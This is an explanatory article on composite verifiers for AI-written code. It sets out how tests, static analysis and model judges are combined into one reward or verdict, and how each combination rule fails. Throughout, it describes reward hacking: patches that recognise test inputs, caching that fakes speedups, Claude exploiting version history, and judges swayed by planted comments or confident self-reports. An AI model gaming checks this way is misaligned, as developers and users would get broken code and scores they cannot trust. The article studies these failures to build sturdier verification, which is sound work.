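# Composite verifiers: judging AI-written code with tests, static analysis and model judges together

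## What a composite verifier is

A composite verifier judges whether an AI system's output, usually code, is good enough by combining the results of two or more checks into one verdict or score. The checks are typically test suites, which run the code; static analysis tools, which inspect it without running it; and model judges, which are language models that grade it. Developers use composite verifiers where people cannot review everything a model writes. They combine checks because each one alone misses some faulty programs.

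Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide of January 2026, contains a compact example. An agent, in the guide's sense, is a language model that calls tools and changes files over many steps. The agent in the example has to repair a login system that lets visitors in when they leave the password field empty, and Anthropic attaches five checks to the task:

- Two required tests try to log in with an empty password and with a null one (a missing value), and pass only if the system refuses.
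- A model judge grades the quality of the code against a rubric, which is a written list of criteria.
- Three static analysis tools go over the program: Astral's *Ruff*, a linter, which flags likely errors and poor style; mypy, a type checker; and Bandit, a scanner for common security problems in Python.
- A state check looks in the security log for a record of a blocked login.
- A check on tool calls requires that the agent opened a file of the authentication code, edited a file and ran the tests.

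Anthropic wrote this list to illustrate the whole range of checks. Coding evaluations typically rely on unit tests (small tests of single pieces of a program) for correctness and a rubric for code quality, according to the guide, with other checks added only as needed. The ordinary composite verifier therefore has two parts rather than all five. *Cowork-Gym* (2026), a system that generates practice environments for agents, uses a fuller one, in which code checks inspect the final files and the agent's steps while a model judge assesses meaning and procedure. The system also tests each verifier on a reference solution and on deliberate failures before using it.

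Anthropic's example doesn't specify how to combine the five results into one verdict. A developer could take a weighted sum, require all five to pass, or mix the two, and these rules would sometimes give different verdicts on the same patch.

### How a verdict can be wrong

A specification gap is a difference between what the checks accept and what the person who set the task wanted. In the login task, that person presumably wanted the system to refuse every login without a valid password, but the two required tests try only two passwords. A false acceptance is faulty work with a passing verdict, as when the verifier passes a patch that rejects empty and null passwords but admits a visitor who types a single space. A false rejection is correct work with a failing verdict. For example, a sound patch may fail because a test requires an error message in wording that the task never mentioned.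 Reward hacking means earning a high score from the checks without doing the job, for example by writing a program that recognises the tests' inputs and returns the expected answers but has no working password check.

An honest mistake can produce a false acceptance too. In reward hacking, the output fits the checks instead of the task, and training can cause this even if the model doesn't plan it.

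Anthropic reports evaluations that scored its models too high and others that scored them too low. In some internal evaluations, Claude gained an unfair advantage by looking through the version history left by earlier attempts. On CORE-Bench, a benchmark about reproducing published research, Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42%, partly because a grader expected "96.124991…" and marked "96.12" as wrong. The score rose to 95% after Anthropic fixed the faults and made the software around the model less restrictive, so the grader accounts for only part of the rise.

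The login example has a weakness of this kind. Its last check requires the agent to use particular tools, but Anthropic advises elsewhere in the guide that it is often better to grade what an agent produced than the path it took, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the designers did not anticipate. If every check had to pass, an agent that fixed the login correctly but opened the source file with a different command would fail.

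### What tests, static analysis and model judges can show

A test gives direct evidence of how a program behaves on the chosen inputs, but not on any others. *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (2026) reports the extreme case, in which AI-written changes to open-source projects could pass every test even though the fix or feature was missing, because the original change had not included a test for it. Only manual inspection of the code revealed this.

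For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, had four maintainers of three open-source projects review 296 AI-written patches. Most had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from Python projects in which a patch succeeds if it makes the failing tests pass without breaking others. The maintainers approved only 68% of the human-written patches that the projects had already merged. After adjusting for this inconsistency, METR still found that about half of the test-passing AI patches would not have been merged. Some of the rejections were for style, which tests do not cover and which the agents might have corrected with feedback. But maintainers also rejected patches that did not solve the issue or that broke other code. These are false acceptances by the tests, which are meant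 to catch such failures. The newest model reviewed dates from September 2025, so the share may well differ for current models.

False rejections looked rare in that study. Maintainers examined test-failing patches for 27 issues and found valid patches for only one. However, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit of the newer benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, found that some tests reject correct solutions because they enforce implementation details that the task description never mentions. Other tests cover so little of the requested feature that incomplete fixes pass. Human reviewers identified this low coverage as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and an agent-assisted review did so in 4.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, counting other faults such as unclear or misleading instructions. The research institute Epoch AI labels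 the older benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

Static analysis needs no test inputs and can reach lines that no test runs. For example, mypy warns when a program tries to add a number to text, an error that would otherwise appear only when that line ran. Bandit turns each file into a syntax tree, a structured outline of the code, and runs its detectors over the tree. But these tools have no information about what the program is meant to do. A login routine that accepts empty passwords can still be tidy and correctly typed. OWASP's *Source Code Analysis Tools*, a reference page from a software-security foundation, lists authentication problems first among the vulnerabilities that are hard to search for automatically. The security scanner in Anthropic's example could therefore easily miss the fault that the agent has to repair.

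*Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) reports that most security scanners also have high false-positive rates, and that the verdicts of two widely used ones, Semgrep and CodeQL, often differ from those of experts on AI-written code.

Pourleyli, Urmi and Melo (2026), in *Beyond Static Guarantees*, studied the opposite error, vulnerabilities that static analysis misses. They ran Bandit and Semgrep on 1,355 Python samples, and neither tool flagged anything in 654 of them. A language model then searched those 654 samples for vulnerabilities and tried to exploit its candidates in an isolated environment. It obtained evidence of a working or partly working exploit in 95 of them (14.5%). Weak password hashing was among the frequent faults that neither scanner flagged. The samples came from collections of security-sensitive and deliberately vulnerable code, so the figure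 doesn't estimate the rate in everyday programs. It could also be too low even for these samples, since the model didn't try to exploit faults it had overlooked.

A model judge can compare the program with the request, which neither a test run nor a scanner can do. Given the task description and the patch, it may notice that the code blocks two particular passwords and ignores the rest. Anthropic lists flexibility and a grasp of nuance among the strengths of such judges. Among their weaknesses, it lists that verdicts vary from run to run and need calibration against human graders. The evidence on how well they agree with people is mixed. *AgentLens* (2026), which describes a system for reviewing the work of coding agents, reports an impression from informal experiments that its judge agreed with human annotators at least as well as the annotators agreed with each other.

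A model judge with respectable average agreement can still be manipulated. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) took 200 contest problems in each of five programming languages, with one right and one wrong solution to each problem, and altered the code without changing what it did. Adding only the comment "correct code" at the top raised the share of wrong Python solutions that OpenAI's GPT-4o passed from 37% to 49%. A comment that misdescribed the task raised the share of correct Python solutions that GPT-4o rejected from 15% to about 40%.

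Those judges are old by now. In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) found a related weakness when they changed the judge's instructions but not the code. When a GPT-based judge had to pick the better of two generated tests, distracting material in the prompt cut its accuracy from 77% to 63%. The finding about comments is a bigger problem for a verifier than this one, because the model being evaluated writes the comments.

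### What the verdict decides

In an evaluation, developers count the verdicts and report a score. They can also base decisions on the verdicts, and then a wrong verdict can lead to a wrong decision.

The most familiar use of a composite verifier is deciding whether to accept a code change. A patch that passes is merged into the code base or skips human review, and a false acceptance puts one faulty change into the product.

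Developers also use verdicts to select among attempts. In *CVeDRL* (2026), one model writes several candidate programs for the same problem, a second model writes unit tests for them, and a majority vote based on the tests picks the winner. Selection favours whatever the verifier rates highest, even when that rating is wrong. Suppose a model cannot solve a task and the verifier passes 2% of wrong attempts. If the model makes fifty independent attempts, the chance that the verifier passes at least one is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%.

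Lastly, the verdict can serve as a training reward. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a minimal version for code, which runs the tests with a three-second limit and returns 1 if they pass and 0 if they fail or time out. A verifier that does well in one role may not do well in another. *Aletheia* (2026), a study of models that score code without executing it, says the best way to train such a verifier probably depends on whether it will select among attempts or supply a reward.

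One method for training on such rewards is GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization. The model makes a group of attempts at the same task and the verifier scores each one; training then makes the attempts that scored above the group's average more probable and those below it less probable, as *COPO* (2025) explains. The strength of the push on an attempt, its advantage, is its distance from the average measured in standard deviations:

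advantage = (score − group average) / standard deviation of the group's scores

This calculation uses only the scores, as *Learning Calibrated Confidence for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) states explicitly, so a flaw that hardly matters in a one-off evaluation can matter a great deal in training. Suppose that, in eight attempts at a hard task, seven fail honestly and one passes by recognising the test inputs. In an evaluation, the hack adds one undeserved success out of eight. Under GRPO, the average score is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the hack receives an advantage of about +2.6 and each honest failure about −0.4. Training therefore reinforces only the hack, and later groups are likely to contain more like it. If some honest solutions had also passed, they would have received the same advantage as the hack.

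False rejections distort training too. If a test wrongly fails some of the correct attempts, GRPO makes those attempts less likely. If it fails all of them, every advantage is zero and, as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes, the scores provide no learning signal.

A developer who finds such a flaw will probably want to add another check. Anthropic expects that when several methods are used together, one will catch what another misses. *AgentLens* similarly argues that reviewing the agent's whole run reduces reward hacking against a narrow test. But the new check is also a proxy for what the developer wanted, and a model trained on the combined score can learn to satisfy the proxy without doing what the developer wanted. It is therefore unclear whether adding checks shrinks the specification gap or only moves it.

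## Rules for combining several checks into one verdict

Anthropic's guide names three rules for combining checks: a weighted score with a threshold, a requirement that every check pass, and a hybrid of the two. Four imaginary attempts at the login task show how much depends on which rule is chosen. Each attempt has three scores between 0 and 1, one each from the tests (the share it passes), static analysis and a model judge. Patch A is correct but plain. Patch B is tidy but fails half the tests. Patch C is a reward hack that reads well but passes every test only by recognising the test inputs. Patch D is correct but untidy.

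| Patch | Tests | Static analysis | Judge | Weighted sum | Tests as gate | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct, plain | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| B: half broken, tidy | 0.5 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.72 | 0 | 0.45 |
| C: special-cases the tests | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| D: correct, untidy | 1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.12 |

### Weighted sums

A weighted sum multiplies each check's score by a weight and adds the results. The fourth column of scores uses these weights:

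score = 0.5 × tests + 0.2 × static analysis + 0.3 × judge

With a threshold of 0.7, the verifier accepts A, B and C, even though B fails half the tests, and rejects D, which works. B scores 0.25 points less than D on the tests but 0.29 more on the other two checks, so its tidiness outweighs its test failures.

The developer could give the tests more weight. If the other two weights stay in a 2 to 3 ratio, D outscores B once the tests carry more than about 54% of the total. But this only fixes the order of these two patches. Even with 80% of the weight on the tests, a patch as tidy as B that passed 90% of them would score 0.91, and D would score 0.87. As long as tidiness counts toward the score and the suite is large enough, a patch can fail a few tests and still outscore D.

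OpenAI's *Graders*, the documentation for the scoring tools in its evaluation and fine-tuning services, describes a "multigrader" that combines several graders through a formula the developer writes. In the example, a model has to output a person's name and email address, and the formula is (name + email) / 2. The email check gives 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise, while the name check gives partial credit for near misses. OpenAI describes an exact email address as important, yet an answer with the right name and the wrong address still earns 0.5.

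That can be a reasonable training reward, though it would be a strange verdict on whether to accept the answer. OpenAI recommends scores that rise gradually as answers improve, because they help show which changes matter during training. A model that gets half the tests to pass has usually made some progress, and a weighted sum reflects it. OpenAI is now retiring these graders. Microsoft's guide to reinforcement fine-tuning allows only one grader, but that grader can be a multigrader, which combines several.

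### Requiring every check to pass

Under the strictest rule, each check has its own pass mark and the verdict is a pass only if the patch reaches all of them. This is the same as multiplying pass/fail terms, each of which is 0 or 1:

verdict = check 1 × check 2 × … × check n

Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026), in *Multi-step SWE*, use this rule throughout a benchmark in which coding agents develop one code base over 5 to 15 successive steps. Most steps earn 1 if they pass every check and 0 otherwise. Steps that ask the agent to make a library faster have the reward

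r = c · v

Here c is 1 if the library's outputs are still correct, including those of functions that the agent sped up in earlier steps, and v is 1 if the speedup exceeds that of the benchmark's reference solution. The speedup is a geometric mean over the functions in question, and a function that became slower counts as unchanged. Under this rule, a library with wrong outputs earns nothing, however fast it is.

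A correct library that narrowly misses the speed target earns nothing either. This may be what the developer wants in an evaluation, but in training, a group made up of such near misses provides no learning signal.

The rule's strictness depends on the pass marks. If a login patch must pass every test and score at least 0.5 on both static analysis and the judge's review, the verifier accepts A and C and rejects B and D. If the developer raises both 0.5 marks to 0.7, the verifier also rejects A and accepts only C, the one with no working password check. Each additional required check can also reject correct work, though how many more outputs it rejects depends on whether the checks tend to fail the same ones.

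Multiplying the raw scores, without pass marks, gives different results. In the last column of the table, the half-broken B beats the correct A by 0.45 to 0.36. Multiplication only stops a patch from making up for a failed check with high scores on others if failure sets that check's score to zero or close to it. Some developers do multiply graded scores. For example, in *AdaGuard*, Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues (2026) trained a model to judge whether user inputs comply with a company's policies, and multiplied the reward for correct verdicts by a judge's score for the quality of the model's reasoning.

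### A gate followed by a quality score

A gate is a check that an output must pass before any other check can earn credit. For the four patches, the rule could be:

score = 0 if any test fails, otherwise 0.4 × static analysis + 0.6 × judge

This ranks the correct D above the broken B, which the weighted sum did not, and it still distinguishes good code from code that merely works. A developer could write it in OpenAI's formula language as floor(tests) × (0.4 × static + 0.6 × judge), because floor rounds any test score below 1 down to 0.

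Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, uses a gate in its benchmark FrontierCode. Maintainers of open-source projects write the criteria for each task and mark some as blockers, which a patch must meet before they would merge it (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). A patch that fails any blocker scores 0. Otherwise its score is a weighted total of the criteria it meets. The checks include tests, build and lint commands, limits on which files the patch may change, and a language model that reviews the changes. Another check runs the agent's own tests on the original, broken code, where they should fail if they detect the problem.

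Blockers can check for things other than correctness, and the choice of blockers can decide the result. In one C++ task, the agent has to route all of a program's warnings through a new logging function. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent the first line of a multi-line warning through the function and wrote the other lines directly to the error stream. The output was the same as if every line had gone through the function, but the patch failed a blocker and scored zero. Lu and colleagues object to the patch because a later change to the logging function could separate the lines. A maintainer could sensibly refuse the patch for that reason, but someone who only wanted the current warnings to appear correctly would call the score a false rejection.

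In *Introducing SWE-1.5*, Cognition's October 2025 announcement of a coding model, Teo, Jha and colleagues list three kinds of grader used in training: tests, rubrics for code quality, and an agent that tries out the finished feature in a web browser. Many of the training environments used all three. The announcement doesn't give the formula for combining the grades, so it is unclear whether good code quality could make up for a failed test.

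A gate can also open gradually. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of lessons from training language models with reinforcement learning, gives the general form:

reward = goal score + gate(goal score) × (sum of the auxiliary scores)

The goal score comes from the primary check and the auxiliary scores from checks on further qualities. The gate is close to zero for wrong answers and opens as answers improve. For an agent that searches for information, the version that worked was

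reward = F1 + F1 × sigmoid(F1) × (sum of the auxiliary scores)

where F1 measures the overlap between the agent's answer and the expected one, and the sigmoid is an S-shaped function that rises from 0.50 to 0.73 as F1 goes from 0 to 1. A completely wrong answer earns nothing for its other qualities, and a perfect one earns 73% of its auxiliary credit.

Suppose the share of passed tests replaces F1, and 0.4 × static analysis + 0.6 × judge replaces the auxiliary scores. The four patches then score 1.69 for C, 1.44 for A, 1.26 for D and 0.79 for B. B gets some credit for partial progress but still comes last. However, a patch as tidy as B that passed 80% of the tests would score 1.32 and rank above D. A gradual gate makes it harder for tidiness to compensate for failed tests, but only a hard gate prevents it.

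### Using the judge to break ties

A developer who distrusts the judge's scores can let it decide only between attempts that the mechanical checks rate equally:

winner = the attempt with the highest judge score among those with the best mechanical result

Among the four patches, A, C and D tie on the tests, and C wins because the judge scores it highest of the three. B cannot win, however high the judge scores it. This rule is for choosing among attempts. It uses only the order of the judge's scores, so it doesn't matter whether the judge tends to score high or low.

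Zhang, Goel and Ahmad (2026), in *When the Judge Should Not Decide*, tested a rule of this kind on question answering. Their mechanical check tests whether an answer appears word for word in the retrieved documents. By default, the system returns the most common candidate answer. It switches to the judge's choice only if that answer passes the check and the most common one does not. If neither passes, it can return a repaired answer that does.

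This rule got 52 answers exactly right on 300 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from several documents. A judge with a free choice got 47, and choosing the majority answer got 46. These differences are small, and the repairs may account for some of them. The check also rejects correct paraphrases. Similarly, a test can wrongly fail a correct patch, and a judge that only breaks ties cannot reverse that failure.

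### Why C wins under every rule

C comes first under the weighted sum, the gate, the product and the tie-break. It scores at least as high as every other patch on each of the three checks, so whatever the weights, it ranks first or tied for first under any rule where a better score on a check never lowers the total. Every rule described so far has this property, and a developer would hardly want one without it. A combination rule can only use differences that at least one check detects, and none of these checks detects that C has no real password check.

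Zeng and colleagues found a case of this in their optimisation steps while trying to break their own benchmark. A program that stored its results and reused them for repeated inputs made an encryption function 194 times faster, compared with 38 times for the reference solution. The program passed an early version of the verifier, and multiplying correctness by speed did not catch it because both terms were 1. They fixed the check by changing the inputs on every timed call and left the combination rule unchanged.

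### Nominal weight and real influence

A check can only separate attempts whose scores on it differ, so tests with a weight of 0.5 may account for much more or much less than half of the outcome.

Take a group that contains only A, C and D, which all pass every test. The tests add 0.5 to each total and have no effect on the ranking. GRPO subtracts the group's average from each score, so the 0.5 disappears from training altogether. From the weighted sums of the three patches, the advantages are −0.14 for A, +1.29 for C and −1.15 for D. Training would push hard against D, a correct patch, purely for being untidy, although half of the nominal weight is on correctness. *CorrGRPO* (2026), which proposes a correction for rewards that overlap, makes the same point about whole training batches: a component with constant scores contributes nothing. (With a fixed acceptance threshold the constant does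 matter, but only by lowering the bar. A threshold of 0.7 leaves just 0.2 for the other two checks to supply.)

When scores do differ, the checks that vary most tend to dominate. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, measure a check's influence by the correlation between its scores and the advantages that GRPO computes from the total. For large groups they prove that

correlation = (variance of the check + its covariances with the other checks) / (standard deviation of the check × standard deviation of the total)

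If the checks vary independently, a check's correlation with the total is its standard deviation divided by the total's. Two independent checks with standard deviations of 1 and 5 have correlations of about 0.20 and 0.98 with the total, so the second almost completely determines what the model learns. If the checks are weighted, the formula applies to each check's scores multiplied by its weight, so halving a check's weight has the same effect as halving its standard deviation.

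Nominal weights can be misleading, as the four patches show. The tests carry half the weight in the weighted sum but have the least influence on it. Their correlation with the total is 0.38, compared with 0.58 for static analysis and 0.57 for the judge. This happens because of how the checks' scores covary. B is the only patch that fails any tests, but it is also one of the tidiest, so the points it gains for tidiness partly offset the points it loses on tests. Static analysis and the judge rank the patches almost identically, so their effects add up.

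A striking example from training comes from translation rather than code. Ichihara and colleagues trained small language models to translate English into Japanese, using the sum of two automatic scores, one for accuracy and one for readability. With a Llama model, ordinary GRPO raised readability from 0.67 to 0.90 while accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60. The model avoided difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped using Japanese characters. One of its outputs was an English paraphrase that scored 0.99 for readability. The likely cause can be seen in the training curves for another of the models, where the readability scores consistently varied more than the accuracy scores.

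### Normalising each check before adding

As a remedy, Ichihara and colleagues propose applying GRPO's formula to each check separately, using the group's average and standard deviation on that check. An attempt's advantage is then the sum of its normalised scores. Each check now varies by the same amount, so if the checks are uncorrelated they all have equal influence. Dividing by the standard deviation also cancels differences in scale, so it no longer matters whether a judge marks out of 1 or out of 10, and a weight applied before normalising has no effect.

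Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, a paper from NVIDIA, apply the weights afterwards:

advantage = weight 1 × normalised score 1 + … + weight n × normalised score n

They then normalise these sums again across the whole training batch, so that the advantages don't grow as developers add checks. Their main argument concerns lost information. Suppose that a group has two attempts and two pass/fail checks, and that the first attempt fails both. If the second attempt passes one check, GRPO gives the pair advantages of about −0.71 and +0.71. If it passes both, the advantages are exactly the same, because GRPO divides by a standard deviation that has also doubled. With separate normalisation, and before the batch step, passing both checks earns +1.41, twice as much as passing one. (These figures use the sample standard deviation, which is slightly larger than the version in the previous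 section.)

Liu and colleagues also tested the method on code. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 24,000 programming problems and rewarded the share of tests passed, short answers, and programs that ran without errors. A program earned credit for brevity only if it passed every test. Separate normalisation changed only the arithmetic of ordinary GRPO, and the gains were modest. With all three rewards, pass rates on four benchmarks were almost unchanged, but over-long answers and crashing programs became rarer. On CodeContests, the share of programs with errors fell from 3.9% to 2.5%. With only the first two rewards, pass rates rose by 1 to 3 percentage points.

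Normalisation can magnify noise when attempts score almost alike. If a judge gives four patches 0.70, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.71, the last patch gets a normalised score of +1.73, which is as far from the average as B's score on the tests (−1.73). A difference of 0.01 in the judge's scores, quite possibly noise, then counts as much as failing half the test suite. *RAGEN-2* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning for agents, derives the corresponding result for ordinary GRPO, where the minimum noise in the training updates grows as the variance of the rewards shrinks. Implementations usually add a small constant to the standard deviation, which *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) describes as a guard against checks whose scores barely vary. The constant helps only if it is large compared with the noise.

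Normalisation also doesn't make overlapping checks independent. When normalised and weighted as before, the four patches score 0.76 (C), 0.06 (A), −0.40 (B) and −0.42 (D). Static analysis and the judge agree so closely that they act as a single tidiness check with half the total weight, so D still comes last despite being correct, though now by only 0.02. And because normalisation compares an attempt with others at the same task, a developer can't use it to decide whether to merge a patch that arrives on its own.

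Another problem is that some checks are much easier to satisfy than others. Liu and colleagues trained a model on mathematics problems with one reward for correct answers and one for staying under a length limit. Lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed the share of over-long answers, with or without separate normalisation. On the hardest problems, the share clearly rose only when the weight was lowered to 0.25. They attribute this to brevity being so much easier than correctness that the model learns it first at almost any weight. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) prove in *Multi-Reward Hacking* that, in a simplified model of training, rules that treat all checks alike can favour the easier one in this way. Liu and colleagues got more predictable results by adding a gate, so that a short answer earned credit only if it was also correct. Lowering the weight on length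 then steadily increased the share of over-long answers.

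## The case that different checks cover each other's gaps

Patch C won under every rule in the previous section because no check detected its fault, so the obvious remedy is to add a check that does. Tests, static analysis and model judges use different evidence about a program, so each can catch faults that the others miss. For example, a model judge with the right criterion in its rubric could detect that patch C contains a list of the test inputs.

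When every check has to pass, this view has a short proof. A patch that passes three checks also passes any two of them, so adding a required check can only shrink the set of patches that the verifier accepts. For a given set of patches, a further check therefore never adds a false acceptance, and it removes one whenever it catches a fault that the others miss. (By the same reasoning, it can never remove a false rejection and may add some.)

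The benefit depends on how much the checks' misses overlap. Suppose the tests pass 20% of faulty patches and the judge passes 30%. If the misses are independent, 6% of faulty patches get past both. If the judge misses every faulty patch that the tests miss, 20% still get past both, so adding the judge catches nothing extra. Encouragingly, a language model in the study by Pourleyli and colleagues found evidence of vulnerabilities that two scanners had both missed.

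The proof assumes that the patches stay the same when the verifier changes. That is true when a verifier picks among finished attempts, but not when a model trains on the verdicts and learns to write different patches.

### Choosing among attempts with tests and a judge

In *R2E-Gym*, Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025) built one verifier that runs tests and another that reads code, measured each alone, and then combined them. Their coding agent, a further-trained version of the open 32-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-Coder, made 26 attempts at each task in SWE-bench Verified. A verifier then chose one attempt per task, and the benchmark's own tests determined whether the chosen patch solved it.

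The first verifier scores patches by running tests. A second agent explores the repository and writes a script of ten tests, which are meant to fail while the bug is present and pass once it is fixed. The verifier also runs the project's existing tests, and any patch that does worse on them than the best candidate scores zero. The remaining patches score one point for each new test they pass.

The second verifier is a model judge with 14 billion parameters, and it runs nothing. It reads the task, the patch and the full transcript of the agent's work, including the agent's written reasoning, and predicts whether the patch is correct by answering YES or NO. Its score is the probability of YES relative to both answers:

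judge's score = P(YES) / (P(YES) + P(NO))

Jain and colleagues trained this judge on 5,700 attempts, half of them successful and half failed. To combine the verifiers, they first drop all but the *n* attempts that the judge rates highest. For those that remain,

combined score = number of new tests passed + judge's score

This unweighted sum works almost like the tie-break rule in the previous section. The judge's score cannot exceed 1 and each passed test adds a full point, so a patch never ranks below one that passes fewer tests, provided that both survive the check on existing tests. The judge removes the least promising attempts at the start, the tests rank the rest, and the judge's score then breaks ties.

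| How the patch is chosen | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| A single attempt, no choice | 34.4% |
| Judge alone | 42.8% |
| Tests alone | 43.7% |
| Judge and existing tests | 47.4% |
| Judge, existing tests and new tests | 51.0% |
| Perfect choice among the 26 attempts | 64.4% |

Each verifier alone closes roughly 30% of the gap between taking a single attempt and always choosing the best one, and together they close about 55%. As the number of attempts grew, each verifier alone stopped improving at a solve rate of around 43%, so having more patches to choose from would probably not have given either one the same gain.

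Jain and colleagues also looked into why the combination helps, and found that the tests often cannot distinguish good patches from bad ones. On most tasks, fewer than a fifth of the new tests gave different results for the best correct patch and the best wrong one. Many didn't reproduce the bug, and many others failed even on the correct solution. Patches therefore often tie on the tests, and the judge's finer score can break those ties. On a few tasks, up to 10% of the tests passed a wrong patch and failed a correct one. The judge's initial filter probably limits the damage from such tests, since the solve rate fell from 51.0% to 49.8% without it.

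The judge has a different weakness. It relies heavily on what the agent wrote about its own work. When Jain and colleagues trained a judge on the patches without the transcripts, its solve rate dropped from 42.8% to 37.6%. They also found that when the judge wrongly approved an attempt at a task from SymPy, a mathematics library, the two passages that received the most weight were the agent's announcements that it had fixed the problem. Such announcements don't affect test results, so here the tests do cover a gap in the judge. But a coding agent could learn to write confident announcements if the judge's score were its reward. This agent wasn't trained on that reward. It learned by imitating successful runs of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

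Adding only the existing tests to the judge accounts for more than half of the improvement over the judge alone. SWE-bench Verified also requires that a patch leave other tests passing, so the verifier was probably running some of the tests that later decided the result. This part of the gain may therefore come from applying the benchmark's criterion early, and only the rest from a second kind of evidence about the patch. Developers have those tests too and should still run them. The benchmark also can't show whether the extra patches were good in ways that its tests don't cover, and many patches in METR's review were not.

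All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and the coding agent was weak by current standards. Stronger coding models leave less room for a verifier to improve results. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), three newer models (Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and MiniMax M2.5) each attempted every task in the same benchmark once and solved 76.1% on average. The best of the three solved 76.8%, a judge choosing among the three attempts at each task reached 78.2%, and a perfect choice would have reached 84.4%.

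Judges have improved as well. *SWE-World* (2026) compares the judge from *R2E-Gym* with a newer one that predicts a detailed test report without running any tests. With eight attempts per task, the older judge raised the solve rate from 55.0% to 59.4%, and the newer one raised it to 68.2%. The newer judge's 13-point gain is larger than the 8 points that Jain and colleagues gained by adding tests to their judge. Combining verifiers may have helped so much in 2025 partly because each one was poor.

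A second check could still help, however. In *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter agent made 32 attempts per task. At least one attempt succeeded on 79.8% of tasks, but the judges picked a successful one on only about 64%. Researchers also continue to build on verifiers that chain tests and judges, as in *LatentSift* (2026), which is designed to reduce the amount of text such a chain has to process.

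### A rubric written from inside the repository

The judge in *R2E-Gym* had no written criteria. Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, a paper from the company Scale AI, added a rubric specific to each task. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 explores the repository, much as a developer might before reviewing a patch, and writes about twenty criteria in four groups:

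- *File change*: the edits are small, in the right place and sufficient for the fix.
- *Specification*: the patch meets the requirements in the description of the issue.
- *Integrity*: the patch doesn't weaken tests, rename things wholesale or add needless dependencies.
- *Runtime*: the code should behave as intended when it runs, without obvious errors.

Each criterion has a weight of 1, 2 or 3, from nice-to-have to must-have. GPT-5 then marks every criterion as met or not met for each patch, and the score is the weighted share:

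score = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

GPT-5 grades using the task, the rubric and the final patch, without running any code. Raghavendra and colleagues withheld the agent's transcript because of the earlier finding that its reasoning can sway a judge.

They tested the rubrics on 16 attempts per task at SWE-bench Verified from each of two open models, and compared them with other ways of choosing a patch:

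| How the patch is chosen | Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 39.6% | 22.6% |
| Generated tests | 49.0% | 33.6% |
| Similarity to a model-written fix | 49.6% | 35.0% |
| Judge without a rubric | 50.2% | 37.1% |
| Judge with a repository-based rubric | 54.2% | 40.6% |
| Perfect choice among the 16 attempts | 65.6% | 51.4% |

Access to the repository accounts for some of the advantage. When Claude wrote rubrics from the issue description alone, the solve rate was 1.4 points lower for Qwen3-Coder and 4.0 points lower for Qwen3-32B. One of these rubrics vaguely required changes to the right code paths, while the version written with repository access named the class and the method to add.

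Raghavendra and colleagues also combined the rubric score with generated tests, following the approach of Jain and colleagues, and the combination did better than either part. Combining checks therefore still helped with a stronger judge and a stronger test writer, although the results above, taken alone, favour a better judge over a combination.

The rubric scores agree well with the benchmark's tests. Their ROC-AUC is 0.886, which means that a randomly chosen patch that passes the tests has a higher rubric score than a randomly chosen patch that fails them about 89% of the time. But a rubric that agreed perfectly with the tests would find nothing they miss, so evidence that the rubric covers gaps in the tests has to come from cases where the two disagree.

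Raghavendra and colleagues sampled 100 tasks and examined patches that passed the tests but scored below 0.7 on the rubric. GPT-5, given the benchmark's tests and the accepted human fix for reference, judged 54% of the failed criteria useful. The leading reasons were that the patch left the root cause in place (17.5%) or neglected edge cases (15.1%), according to *Agentic Rubrics*, Scale's shorter account of the work (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026).

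In one example from Matplotlib, a plotting library, saving a figure that contained a smaller inset plot could crash the program when the user asked for tight margins. The AI-written patch avoided the crash by returning a box of size zero instead of the inset's real dimensions. The patch passed the tests but didn't meet the rubric, which also required the inset to keep its correct size and position in the saved image.

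The other 46% of the failed criteria were not useful. Some required one of several valid fixes, and others duplicated another criterion or conflicted with the task. The Matplotlib rubric also has two criteria that require the patch to set the same attribute before the same function call, so a sound fix that worked differently would lose points twice. Even the human-written fixes that the projects had accepted scored only 0.82 on average.

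A developer who rejected every patch scoring below 0.7 would therefore catch some real faults that the tests miss, but close to half of the objections would be spurious. That estimate is shaky because GPT-5 both marked the criteria and assessed the value of those marks. Raghavendra and colleagues conclude that the rubrics are often right when they disagree with the tests, but by their own count the rubrics are wrong almost as often.

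### Using a judge to repair the tests

A judge can also help before any patch exists, by inspecting the tests. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, Alibaba, 2026) describes such a judge for training tasks that the team generates automatically from changes to GitHub projects. The generating software confirms that each task's tests fail on the old code and pass on the fixed code, but not that they test what the instructions ask for.

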